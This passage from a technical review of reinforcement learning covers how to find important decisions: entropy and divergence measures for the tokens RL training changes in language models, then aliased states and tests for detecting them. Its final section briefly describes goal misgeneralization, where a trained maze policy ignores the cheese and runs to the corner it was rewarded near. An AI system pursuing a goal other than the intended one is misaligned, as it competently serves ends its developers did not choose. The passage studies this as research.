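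Sampling enough actions to measure every state would take too much compute during training, so CARL uses the entropy of the model's actions as a substitute. Critical states tended to have higher entropy, but the two groups overlapped considerably. A randomly chosen critical state had higher entropy than a randomly chosen non-critical one about 71% of the time. Entropy reflects the p(1 − p) part of the gradient but not the value gap.

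## Policy entropy and the tokens that reinforcement learning changes

CARL treats high entropy as a sign that a state is critical, while Huang and colleagues looked for low entropy. Most language model researchers agree with CARL and focus on forking tokens, where entropy is high. The two views don't contradict each other, because they apply to policies that are undecided for different reasons.

Huang and colleagues trained their policies with a bonus for acting randomly. For a single choice with such a bonus, the policy that earns the most follows a standard formula:

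π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a) / α)

Here α is the weight of the bonus. Suppose α is 0.2 and there are two actions. If they are equally good, the best policy takes each half the time and has an entropy of 1 bit. If one is better by 1, the policy takes it 99.3% of the time and has an entropy of 0.06 bits. Acting randomly loses no reward when the actions are equally good, so the policy strongly favors one action only in states where that action is better.

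A language model first learns to predict the next token of existing text. It gives one token nearly all the probability where writers almost always continue in the same way, such as in the middle of a long word. It spreads the probability over several tokens where writers differ, whether in how they approach a problem or in whether they write "thus" or "so". Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, also attribute this pattern to pretraining and to the need for fluent text. They think a bonus for randomness suits language models badly because it also increases randomness at the many positions where the next token should be nearly certain.

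Another difference is that Huang and colleagues wanted to know how much harm a wrong action would do, while most researchers who study forking tokens look for places where training can improve the policy. For example, a model that has just written "3 × 17 =" is nearly certain of the next digit. A wrong digit would probably ruin the answer, so the value gap is large, but by the policy-gradient argument in the previous section, training can improve almost nothing at that position.

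An experiment by Wang, Yu and colleagues fits both views. They varied the *temperature*, a number that divides the logits before softmax. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Raising it only at high-entropy positions worked much better than raising it only at low-entropy ones, where it could turn the text into nonsense. Lowering it did more harm at the high-entropy positions. So high-entropy positions benefit from variety, but a random token at a low-entropy position can do a lot of damage.

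### Training on a fifth of the tokens

To see how common forking tokens are, Wang, Yu and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, solve problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition. Of more than a million tokens, 50.64% had an entropy below 0.01 and only 20% had one above 0.672. A coin toss between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 in natural logarithms, which are usual in machine learning, so at about four positions in five the choice of token was less uncertain than a coin toss.

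The words with the highest average entropy included "however", "thus", "suppose" and "since", which often link one step of an argument to the next. Word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas had the lowest.

The researchers then trained three base models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They trained each model once on all tokens and once on only the 20% with the highest entropy in each batch. The models wrote complete answers in both cases.

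| Base model | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top 20% | Six benchmarks, all tokens | Six benchmarks, top 20% | Answer length in tokens, all → top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 25.4% | 26.3% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 4,022 → 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.1% | 42.9% | 61.4% | 64.4% | 4,752 → 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.6% | 56.7% | 66.6% | 70.7% | 5,849 → 7,227 |

The 8B model did about as well as it did with training on all tokens, and the larger models did better. The 32B model gained 11.04 points on AIME 2025, or about three more of the 30 problems. The 8B model did much worse when trained on only the other 80% of tokens.

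That failure is less surprising given that nearly two-thirds of the lower 80% are tokens with an entropy below 0.01, which contribute little whether or not training includes them. It is more surprising that leaving out the lower 80% helped the larger models. Wang, Yu and colleagues suggest that training on only the top 20% kept the models exploring, since their overall entropy stayed higher than with the top 10%, the top 50% or all tokens. The exact share of tokens used made little difference on the 8B model.

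These subsets were all chosen by entropy, so the results don't show how well training on a random fifth of the tokens would have worked. The models trained on forking tokens also wrote answers that were 24% to 61% longer on average, and the extra reasoning may account for some of the gain.

The advantage seems to depend on the size of the model. Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Matter?*, tried the top-20% rule on Qwen2.5 models, which are older and smaller. Average accuracy on two families of competitions went from 12.15% with plain GRPO to 11.64% with the rule at 1.5 billion parameters, from 18.53% to 17.86% at 3 billion, and from 29.05% to 29.88% at 7 billion. Lv and colleagues used a single random seed, so differences this small could be noise. The results fit the trend in the table, but the study didn't include models of the size where the rule helped most.

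### Where training changes the model

Another way to find the tokens that matter is to train a model normally and see where it has changed. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, did this as part of Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team:

1. Let the trained model write an answer.
2. At each position, give the base model the same text so far and record both models' probabilities for the next token.
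3. Compute the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence between the two sets of probabilities.

The JS divergence compares each model with the average of the two, M:

JS = ½ D_KL(π_base ‖ M) + ½ D_KL(π_trained ‖ M), where M = ½ (π_base + π_trained)

The divergence is 0 when the two models give every token the same probability, and it is at most 0.69. Suppose the base model gives one token a probability of 80% and another 20%. If training changes these to 85% and 15%, the divergence is about 0.002. If training swaps them, it is 0.19. Meng and colleagues call a divergence above 0.1 high.

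On AIME 2024, the divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions in a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained with DAPO, and at more than 98% in SimpleRL, a version whose training restricted changes more tightly. Changes were most common at the start of an answer, where the model chooses its approach, and became somewhat more common again at the end.

These figures leave out some changes in confidence. Before comparing the models, Meng and colleagues kept only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 70%, because the models sampled their answers that way. If training raises a token's probability from 75% to 99%, the position counts as unchanged, since both models would always write that token. The pattern was similar when they compared the estimated full distributions.

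The kind of word at a position is weak evidence of whether training changed the model's predictions there. "The" was one of the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, but at most of its occurrences the two models' predictions barely differed.

Even where the models diverged strongly, training mostly reordered tokens that were already likely under the base model. The trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three in over 80% of these cases with DAPO and over 90% with SimpleRL. With DAPO, only about 5% of the trained model's most likely tokens in these cases had a probability below 1% in the base model. This is expected with policy gradient training, because a model learns little about tokens it almost never samples.

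Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, changed far more positions. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on 42,000 examples from a dataset of another model's reasoning. The fine-tuned model diverged from the base model throughout the answer and more often favoured tokens to which the base model had given a low probability. But reinforcement learning used answers the model had written itself, while fine-tuning used another model's answers, so the difference may come from the text as much as from the method.

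### Swapping tokens in both directions

A change in probabilities may not affect the answer, so Meng and colleagues let one model write the text and had the other choose the next token wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. After a set number of these interventions, the first model finished the answer alone. The table gives the approximate number of changed tokens needed to recover or erase training's benefit on AIME 2024. It excludes interventions that left the token unchanged.

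| Model writing the text | Source of swapped tokens | Tokens changed per answer | Share of answer | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 | 5% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

On AIME 2025, about 13 tokens from SimpleRL raised the base model's score from 5.3% to more than 14%, above SimpleRL's own 12.7%. The results agree with *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, where the trained model's choices at about 4% of positions recovered most of the gain.

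This follows partly from the design, because if the trained model chooses wherever the two models disagree, the mixture differs from it only where they nearly agree. For a version of the rule that uses KL divergence, Meng and colleagues prove that the total divergence between the mixture and the trained model is at most the threshold times the expected number of positions left to the base model. With their threshold of 0.03 and answers of about 1,000 tokens, the bound is roughly 30. That is far too loose to guarantee that accuracy recovers, so the low number of swaps is still a real finding.

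Accuracy rose steadily with the number of swaps. The benefit of training therefore seems to be spread over dozens or hundreds of choices that each help a little on average, so few of them would stand out as critical on their own.

Meng and colleagues did not test swaps at random positions as a control. This matters little when the trained model's tokens are inserted into the base model's text. The two models usually have the same most likely token at a random position, so most swaps there would change nothing, and random changes would be unlikely to triple a model's accuracy.

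The control matters more in the other direction, because the base model's tokens could lower accuracy for two reasons. They may undo what training taught, or the trained model might cope badly with any 29 tokens that it wouldn't have written itself. Inserting equally unusual tokens at other positions would help to separate these explanations. The base model's tokens were mostly plausible and often interchangeable to a human reader, but Meng and colleagues conclude that these models are sensitive to wording. Even a choice between synonyms can therefore affect a model's answer, which makes the second explanation harder to rule out.

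The researchers also tested whether training improves when the tokens it changes most get more weight. They multiplied each token's advantage by a factor that rose from 1 towards 1.15 the more the latest update had changed the token's probability. A 7-billion-parameter model then averaged 45.05% on three sets of problems, compared with 42.48% for ordinary DAPO. But the opposite rule, which lowered the factor from 1 towards 0.85 for the most changed tokens, reached 44.92%, so the experiment gives no reason to favour those tokens.

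### Where entropy is a poor guide

Wang, Yu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mainly alters the entropy of tokens whose entropy was already high. Meng and colleagues found that SimpleRL mostly changes positions where the base model was uncertain, but that DAPO also changes many where it was confident. These findings can both be true, because training can change which token is most likely without changing the entropy. If a model gives one token 95% and another 5%, and training swaps them, the entropy stays the same but the JS divergence between the old and new distributions is 0.49. A rule that selects high-entropy tokens would miss this position both before and after training.

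Lv and colleagues propose a score that also depends on which token the model picked. Their *relative surprisal index* (RSI) is:

RSI = 1 + ln π(token) / H

Here H is the entropy at that position, computed with natural logarithms. The index is positive if the token was more likely than average for the position and negative if it was less likely. If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, both have an RSI of 0. If one has a probability of 90% and the other 10%, their RSIs are 0.68 and −6.1.

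Training then uses only tokens within a certain range, which leaves out both predictable tokens and very surprising ones. For the 3B model the range was −6 to 0.9, so training would include the 90% token but not the 10% token. The method beat GRPO by 2.1 to 3.3 points on the three models and shortened their answers, so longer reasoning can't explain the gain.

But the upper limit differed between the models. With a limit of 0.9 for all three, the gains were 0.54, 3.30 and 0.08 points, so the benefit depends heavily on this setting. Lv and colleagues also report that RSI finds more of the positions with a high JS divergence than entropy does. A rule that selects more tokens will tend to find more of these positions, so the comparison is conclusive only if both rules select the same number of tokens.

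#### Planning tokens

A direct way to check whether forking tokens are real forks is to ask what they do in the argument. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, separate *planning tokens*, which steer the reasoning, from *execution tokens*, which carry it out. They find planning tokens in three steps:

1. Collect all phrases of three to five tokens from a large set of successful solutions.
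2. Group phrases with similar meanings.
3. Keep the 20% of groups that appear in the most solutions.

Every token in these phrases, such as "let's try a different approach", counts as a planning token. Most planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of those high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude that many of the other high-entropy tokens reflect variation in wording or calculation that doesn't change the approach.

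But planning tokens are rare, so they could never make up much of such a large group. If 5% of all tokens were planning tokens and 60% of those were in the top 30% by entropy, planning tokens would make up 10% of the high-entropy group, twice their share of the whole text. Entropy would then be a useful but insufficient clue. The list of phrases is also incomplete, as the researchers acknowledge, and they chose the phrases by how common they are, without testing whether each one affects the answer.

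They then gave planning tokens extra credit during training:

new advantage = A + 0.2 |A|

This increases the reward for planning tokens in successful answers and reduces their penalty in failed ones. On an instruction-tuned Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, it raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 60.0% with GRPO to 65.1%. On Llama-3.1-8B, scores rose on four benchmarks and fell on two. On Qwen2.5-7B, adding a bonus for entropy at every token lowered accuracy on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems from 77.6% with plain GRPO to 57.4%, while extra credit for planning raised it to 80.2%. The results fit the finding of Bogdan and colleagues that plans affect the answer more than calculations do.

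The tokens most useful to train on may also change during training. Several of the models that Wang, Xu and colleagues followed quickly became more certain about execution tokens, and their later improvement came with a growing variety of planning phrases. In stronger models, the first phase was short or absent. A calculation that a weak model still gets wrong may therefore be worth training on, even if a stronger model would learn nothing from it.

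#### Rock and pillar tokens

*Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for important tokens by forbidding them. It studied *on-policy distillation*, in which a small student model writes an answer and a larger teacher model computes its own probabilities at each token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This method gives feedback on every token and needs no reward for the final answer, so the results may not carry over to RLVR.

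The student's predictions still differed from the teacher's on some tokens after training had levelled off. Jiang and colleagues call these *rock tokens*. Rock tokens made up about 18% of the tokens in a typical answer and included formatting marks, line breaks, digits and words such as "So" and "Wait".

The researchers then tested 200 candidate tokens by preventing the student from writing them, one token at a time. They called a token a *pillar* if banning it lowered accuracy by at least one percentage point and the drop was statistically significant. Only seven candidates (3.5%) were pillars on a set of mathematics problems, and only three (1.5%) were on a test of following instructions. The change in accuracy had almost no correlation with entropy (absolute correlation below 0.07), with how common the token was, or with how strongly the models disagreed about it.

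This is weaker evidence against entropy than it seems. Nearly all the candidates had an effect close to zero, so a few pillars would produce little correlation between effect and any other measure. Forbidding a token everywhere also tests the word's overall effect, not its effect in a particular state. "Wait" may decide the outcome at one point and make no difference at twenty others, and a model that can't write it may use "Hold on" instead.

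Jiang and colleagues did include a random control in another experiment. They trained one student while ignoring the rock tokens and the text around them, and another while ignoring random stretches of similar length and token frequency. Ignoring the rock tokens lowered accuracy somewhat, but ignoring the random stretches lowered it much more. The choice of tokens clearly mattered here, and the tokens where student and teacher persistently disagreed contributed less to accuracy than average.

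### The top-two margin

Another weakness of entropy is that very different probability distributions can have the same entropy. Suppose a model is evenly split between two tokens at one position, and at another it gives one token 90% and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over 40 others. Both positions have an entropy of 1 bit, but only the first is a close decision.

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Entropy*, respond by training only on the 10% of tokens whose whole probability distributions differ most from the average over the answer, as measured by JS divergence. On Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, this raised the chance that at least one of four attempts was correct by an average of 4.58% over three other methods, including training on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy.

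A simpler alternative is the *top-two margin*, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, use to decide how much credit each token gets. It is the difference between the two highest probabilities:

M = p₁ − p₂

In the example above, the margin is 0 at the evenly split position and about 0.9 at the other. Liu and colleagues convert it into a score h, which is 1 for margins up to 0.3, 0 for margins of 0.9 or more, and falls in a straight line in between. Each token's share of the advantage then depends on its score:

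1. If the answer has a positive advantage, give each token a weight of 4ʰ. If the advantage is negative, use 4⁻ʰ.
2. Divide each weight by the average weight in the answer.
3. Multiply the answer's advantage by the result.

Suppose an answer with a positive advantage has three tokens with margins of 0.98, 0.60 and 0.20. Their scores are 0, 0.5 and 1, and their weights are 1, 2 and 4. Dividing each weight by their average gives the tokens 0.43, 0.86 and 1.71 times the answer's advantage. With a negative advantage the order reverses, so the token with the largest margin gets the largest share of the penalty. In both cases, the average over the tokens still equals the answer's advantage. The method needs no extra run of the model because training already computes the probabilities.

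Liu and colleagues compared this with GRPO on six sets of competition problems. The accuracy of MiniCPM5-2B-Base, a 2-billion-parameter model, rose from 29.40% to 35.95%, an average gain of 6.55 points over five random selections of training problems (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 9.0). Qwen3-4B-Base gained 4.75 points, from 23.04% to 27.79%, but with only three selections this result was not statistically significant in a t-test. Accuracy rose by 11 to 12 points on problems that the GRPO models solved in some, but no more than 75%, of their attempts, and barely changed on problems they solved more often.

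The gain may have little to do with finding the right tokens, because the new method also made answers two to three times as long. The average rose from 1,208 to 3,275 tokens for MiniCPM and from 1,621 to 3,697 for Qwen. Across the ten MiniCPM runs, the correlation between accuracy and length was 0.87. The two largest gains came in the comparisons where the GRPO model wrote unusually short answers, averaging 652 and 831 tokens. Part of the gain could therefore come from preventing a collapse in length that a better-tuned baseline would have avoided.

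Liu and colleagues did not compare the margin with entropy or with random scores, so they don't claim that the margin finds forks better than entropy does, or even that it matters which tokens receive the credit. They propose both comparisons, along with a GRPO baseline with answers of the same length.

The margin leaves out the long tail of unlikely tokens, but like entropy, it doesn't distinguish a choice between methods from a choice between synonyms, or a confident mistake from a confident right answer.

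## Aliased states: different situations that look the same to the policy

All the measures so far compare actions within one state, so they mislead when two different states look the same to the policy. Aliasing in the *observation* happens when the input lacks the information to distinguish them. For example, a single frame of Pong doesn't show the ball's direction. Extra frames or a memory can fix this. Aliasing in the *learned representation* happens when the input contains the information but the network doesn't preserve the distinction. Even with several frames of Pong, the network may still produce nearly the same internal activity for an approaching ball and a receding one, and extra input does not fix this.

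### When merging states does harm

Zijie Huang (2026), in *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy*, uses a standard identity to separate harmless from harmful aliasing for a single decision. For each group of situations that the representation merges, the cost of merging is:

cost = minₐ Σₕ p(h) ℓ(h, a) − Σₕ p(h) minₐ ℓ(h, a)

Here p(h) is how often situation h occurs and ℓ(h, a) is the loss from taking action a in it. The first term is the loss from the best single action for the whole group, and the second is the loss if the policy could choose separately in each situation. The difference is zero exactly when one action is best in every situation in the group. If two situations need different actions and each mistake has a loss of 1, the formula becomes m × min(p, 1 − p), where m is how often the group occurs and p is the fraction of those occurrences that come from one of the situations.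 For example, a merged pair that makes up 10% of decisions and splits 70 to 30 causes avoidable errors in 3% of decisions.

Harmful aliasing can hide a critical state completely. For example, two equally common states might share an observation but have action values of (1, 0) and (0, 1). A network that estimates values from the observation learns the averages, (0.5, 0.5), so every value-gap formula gives zero, although the gap in each true state is 1. If the policy picks both actions equally often, the first action has an advantage of 0.5 in one state and −0.5 in the other, so the expected gradient is zero and training doesn't help. The observation looks as unimportant as Pong with the ball far away, yet the policy earns only half of what it could.

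If the first state makes up 80% of the visits, the averages are (0.8, 0.2) and the measured gap is 0.6. A search would now flag the observation, but as an ordinary critical state that the policy handles well. The score would not show that the policy is wrong on one visit in five.

Replaying from saved simulator states can expose the problem, because the simulator stores the true state. If the policy always takes the first action, replacing it with a random one lowers the return by 0.5 on average in the first state and raises it by 0.5 in the second. Grushin and colleagues' true criticality measure would show both effects, whereas in StateMask they could cancel.

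### McCallum's maze

Merging states with the same best action seems safe, but it can spoil a decision made somewhere else. McCallum, in *Reinforcement Learning with Selective Perception and Hidden State*, a doctoral thesis from 1995, proves that the distinctions needed to represent the best policy may not be enough to learn it. The proof uses a maze with three junctions. El Asri and Trischler (2019), in *A Study of State Aliasing in Structured Prediction with RNNs*, give these rewards for it:

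| Junction | Turn right | Turn left |
|---|---|---|
| Start (facing south) | −0.5, leads to A | −0.7, leads to B |
| A (facing north) | 0.7 | −1 |
| B (facing north) | 1 | −1.3 |

In their version, an episode has two turns. Going left and then right earns 0.3, while going right twice earns 0.2. If the policy has only a compass that shows whether it is facing north, A and B look the same to it. It can still follow the best route by turning left when facing south and right when facing north.

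The trouble comes from *bootstrapping*, which many algorithms use to estimate action values. They add the immediate reward to the estimated value of the next observation, instead of waiting for the full return. If training visits A and B equally often, turning right at the merged junction is estimated at 0.85. Turning right at the start is then estimated at −0.5 + 0.85 = 0.35 and turning left at 0.15, so the algorithm chooses right. The value gap at the start has the wrong sign, even though the start itself is not aliased. Visiting A and B in other proportions doesn't help, because both turns at the start still lead to the same merged value and the shorter corridor gets the higher estimate.

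El Asri and Trischler found that networks can create this aliasing themselves. They gave recurrent networks the exact junction as input and trained each type 50 times with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient algorithm. One type, the LSTM, settled on the inferior route in 14 runs, and another, the GRU, in 10. In one failed run they examined, the network's internal states for A and B became almost identical. When they changed the rewards so that A and B had different best actions, failures dropped to 0 for the LSTM and 4 for the GRU. They argue that because a policy network only has to output action probabilities, training does little to keep two states apart if both need the same output. With DQN, which learns action values, the LSTM failed 5 times and the GRU twice, which they attribute to too little exploration.

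The merging may be partly a result of the failure instead of its cause. REINFORCE learns from full returns, which merged states don't distort. But while the policy still turns at random at the second junction, going right at the start is better on average (−0.65, compared with −0.85 for going left). If the policy behaves the same way at A and B, going left becomes better only once it turns right there more than 83% of the time. A policy that commits to the right-hand route before then stops visiting B, so nothing trains the network to represent B separately. The experiment with changed rewards is better evidence that a shared best action contributes to the merging, but all these networks had only two hidden units.

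### Aliasing bias

*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) names the distortion and gives a formula for it. In its example, one door leads to a room with a treasure and another to a room with a tiger. Outside, the policy can see which door it faces, and it can either enter or swap to the other door. Both rooms are dark, so they produce the same observation. Once inside, the policy stays forever and receives a reward of 1 per step if the treasure is there. Each episode is equally likely to start at either door or in either room.

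No action matters inside the rooms, so merging them is harmless by the single-decision test. The table shows how merging affects the values of a policy that always enters, with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Observation | True value | Bootstrapped value | True value of entering minus swapping | Bootstrapped value of entering minus swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure door | 9 | 4.5 | 9 | 0.45 |
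| Tiger door | 0 | 4.5 | −8.1 | 0.45 |
| Dark room | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Both doors are highly critical, but bootstrapping makes them look almost unimportant, and it favours entering the tiger's room. Lambrechts and colleagues call the distance between the true and the bootstrapped values the *aliasing bias*. They bound it as follows:

‖Q − Q̃‖ ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × ‖E[Σₖ γᵏᵐ TV(b̂ₖₘ, bₖₘ)]‖

Q̃ is the bootstrapped value, and the double bars denote a root-mean-square average over the states and actions the policy visits. The vector b gives the probability of each true state given the whole history, while b̂ gives the same probabilities using only what the policy has kept of that history. TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 if b and b̂ are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The algorithm collects m real rewards before it bootstraps, and a larger m reduces the bound.

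For instance, after the policy enters the treasure room, the treasure is certain given the history but only 50% likely given the darkness, a distance of 0.5. The bound is loose (20 times the actual bias in this example), so it is more useful for explaining where the bias comes from than for measuring it.

The bias disappears if the critic, the network that estimates values, receives the true state during training. Lambrechts and colleagues prove this for critics that are linear in a set of features and for policies with a fixed form of memory. A critic with the true state could also recover the hidden value gaps in the averaging example, but the policy couldn't act on them because it would still receive the same observation in both states. Engineers can usually supply the true state only in a simulator.

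### Splitting states by what happens next

Without access to the true state, we have to detect aliasing from the policy's own experience. McCallum describes an algorithm from the early 1990s called Lion, which looks for states that give inconsistent rewards and assigns them values so low that the policy never returns to them. This works only if the world is deterministic and some route to the goal avoids every aliased state. In the tiger problem, Lion would keep the policy away from the treasure too.

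*Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* (Chrisman, 1992) instead has the program learn a model that tracks things it can't currently see. The method splits a state in two when the split improves predictions of future observations. McCallum objects that the model grows with everything the program can perceive, however simple the task.

McCallum, in *Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory* (1993), therefore splits a state only when this helps to predict the return:

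1. Group the visits to a state by the state that came before.
2. For each group and each action, compute a confidence interval for the return that followed.
3. If the intervals for an action don't all overlap, replace the state with several copies, one for each cluster of overlapping intervals.
4. Continue training with the larger set of states and repeat the test.

Random rewards widen the intervals in every group but don't create systematic differences between groups, so the test can distinguish aliasing from chance. Nested sampling, which Chen and colleagues used to find trainable states, also compares differences between groups with differences within them. In the maze, turning right at the merged junction earns 1 after a left turn and 0.7 after a right turn. The test would therefore split the junction, even though the best action is the same in both cases.

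A later version, U-Tree, can look further back and consider one feature of the observation at a time. It stores all its experiences and sorts them with a decision tree. It adds a branch when a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions, shows that returns differ between the two sides of the split. McCallum tested it in *Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning* (1996) on a simulated highway, where the policy had to choose where to look as well as when to change lanes. The simulator had more than 21,000 states and 2,500 possible observations, and some decisions required a memory of three steps. Remembering three observations everywhere would have required about 16 billion internal states, but U-Tree needed 143. It also did better than a policy an expert had written by hand in two hours.

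In *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies*, Jodogne and Piater (2007) adapted the idea to camera images. Their program starts with all images in one class, uses the rewards to find classes that mix different situations, and splits those classes by local visual details. Splits that prove useless can hurt generalisation, so they added a step that merges similar classes. They tested the method on simulated navigation tasks and a simulated car.

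### The lambda discrepancy

The bootstrapped values in the tiger problem differ from the average full returns, and an observer can compute both without knowing which room is which. Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, turned this into a test. A standard family of learning algorithms, TD(λ), has a setting λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the algorithm bootstraps after every step, and at λ = 1 it uses full returns. The test works as follows:

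1. Fix a policy and collect experience with it.
2. Estimate the action values twice, with two different settings λ₁ and λ₂.
3. Compute the root-mean-square difference over the observations o and actions a that occurred:

Λ = √E[(Q^λ₁(o, a) − Q^λ₂(o, a))²]

Allen and colleagues prove that Λ is zero whenever the observation identifies the state. They also prove that if Λ is non-zero for one policy in an environment, it is non-zero for almost all policies there.

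One of their examples is a corridor that starts on a blue or red square and ends at a junction, where the colour of the first square determines the correct turn. Suppose the correct turn earns 1 and the wrong one 0, and the policy, which has no memory, turns up two-thirds of the time. If up is correct after blue, the average full return is 2/3 from a blue start and 1/3 from a red one. Bootstrapping gives 1/2 for both, because the two kinds of corridor look the same. The two estimates therefore differ at the start squares but agree at the junction, where the policy needs the missing information. So the measure can show that an environment contains aliasing, but finding the aliased state itself requires a further search.

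The measure can also miss aliased states. In another example, the policy sees two colours in turn and must go up only if they belong to the same family. Neither colour predicts the reward by itself, so both estimates are zero everywhere, and Λ is zero for every policy. Allen and colleagues found that giving the policy one bit of memory, with random rules for updating it, almost always makes the discrepancy nonzero.

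They then used the measure in training. A recurrent network learned two value estimates with different settings, and training reduced the difference between them along with the usual losses. This raised returns significantly in all four test environments: Battleship, a version of Pac-Man with short-range sensors, and two sizes of a rock-sampling rover task. In the larger rover task, the ordinary networks learned only to leave immediately for a reward of 10.

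These environments are large (Battleship has at least 2¹⁰⁰ states), but the experiments measured returns, not whether the discrepancy correctly identified aliasing. The theorems apply to converged value estimates. While a network is still learning, the two estimates can also differ because of ordinary error.

### Probing the network for the hidden state

The tests above rely on rewards and observations. An experimenter who knows the true state can test more directly by checking whether it can be read from the network's internal activity. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, did this with hidden automata, simple machines that move between a few states as symbols arrive. In each task, the policy sees the symbols but not the state. It chooses about half of the symbols, the rest are random, and it receives a reward of 1 if the machine ends in an accepting state. In the parity task,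 the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, and an even total earns the reward.

Allchin made three measurements for each task:

- **Reward relative to the best possible.** Because the automaton is known, working backwards from the last step gives the best achievable success rate. In the parity task the policy can guarantee a win if it controls the last symbol and otherwise wins half the time, so the best rate is 75%. Random play wins 50%, which is a score of 0.67.
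- **A state probe.** A linear classifier tries to predict the true state from the network's activity. Its score is (accuracy − m) / (1 − m), where m is the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. An accuracy of 70% when m is 40% gives 0.5, the threshold for passing.
- **Capacity.** The same kind of network learns to predict the state from correct answers. If it succeeds, a failed probe after reinforcement learning isn't due to the network's design.

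Allchin tested 153 new automata with three to seven states. Of these, 103 were *permutation automata*, in which no symbol sends two different states to the same next state. Parity has this property. Every 1 flips the state and no symbol resets it, so an early symbol still affects the final state. Of the 103 permutation automata, 86 failed the state probe, compared with 20 of the other 50. The networks could represent the state in every case. Allchin suggests that the random symbols keep the effect of early choices from showing up in the final reward, but the proof assumes a policy that doesn't react to later symbols.

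The result doesn't depend much on the probe, since a nonlinear classifier confirmed 103 of the 106 failures. Allchin also checked whether some failures were harmless because the network merged only states that need the same treatment. No verdict changed after Allchin merged states that had the same best actions and the same value at every remaining length.

Most of the 106 policies that failed the probe also earned poor rewards. Their median score was 0.48 and only two reached 0.85, so policies that performed well without tracking the state were rare here. The probe was more useful for telling apart two kinds of poor performance. In a task about recognising the ending 1000, the state was easy to read from the network, but the policy scored only 0.41. In a task based on barcode checksums, the policy also did badly, and the probe did no better than chance. The reward alone would not show that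 the first policy needs better control and the second needs a better representation.

Even when a state can be read from a network's activity, it may have no influence on the action. In a similar task, Allchin edited the network's activity to represent a different state and checked whether the chosen action changed to match. Across five training runs, the action changed to match in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for edits in a random direction. In two of the runs, the edit did no better than a random one.

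### What a certificate would require

Zijie Huang asks what it takes to *certify* that a representation has zero harmful aliasing. The certifier takes actions, observes the results and eventually gives a verdict. The probability of a wrong verdict must be at most δ in every environment on a list of candidates. The actions also incur losses in the task, but the certifier doesn't observe those losses.

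For small δ, the lowest achievable loss is approximately C log(1/δ), and the paper gives a procedure that achieves it. The constant C is the smallest loss at which a mix of actions provides one unit of evidence, measured by KL divergence, against every candidate with the opposite verdict. If there is one such candidate, and the only test incurs a loss of 0.1 and provides 0.5 units of evidence, C is 0.2. The total loss is then about 0.6 to certify with δ = 5% and about 1.4 with δ = 0.1%.

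The guarantee requires a finite list of candidate environments that includes the true one, known probabilities for every observation, a fixed representation, and candidates that can be distinguished using the available actions. If two candidates produce the same observations but need opposite verdicts, no amount of testing can show which verdict is correct. Huang describes the method as certification within a known model, not as a general test of learned representations, and checks it only on small numerical examples.

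The methods differ most in what the experimenter has to know:

| Method | What it needs | Does it locate the aliased states? | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting by return | Many visits to each state | Yes | Highway simulator, 143 internal states |
| Lambda discrepancy | Two accurate value estimates | No | Recurrent networks in large games, as a training aid |
| State probe | The true state at every step | Yes, from the probe's errors | Automata with up to 20 states, networks of about 63,000 parameters |
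| Certification | A complete list of possible environments | No, it judges the whole representation | Small numerical examples |

None of these studies shows that a method can find the aliased states in a large network. A preliminary experiment comes closest, in which Allchin adapted Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to the automaton tasks. On counting tasks, the probe scored 0.48 to 0.62 after 8 symbols but 0.13 to 0.25 after 24. However, the models had to act without writing out their reasoning, and a model that can write may keep the count in its text.

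## Ambiguous states: situations in which training left the goal open

In an aliased state, the policy lacks information about its situation. The training data can also lack information and may fit several goals equally well. Training then leaves open which goal the policy will pursue in a new situation.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a policy trained on a game in which a mouse earns a reward for finding cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When the researchers then put it in random places, the mouse ignored it and ran to the corner. The policy could see the whole maze, including the cheese, but going to the cheese and going to the corner had required the same moves throughout training.

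Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. The policy still acts competently in the new environment but pursues a goal other than the one it was rewarded for. A mouse that kept running into walls would show a failure of capability instead.

### A definition that needs a list of goals

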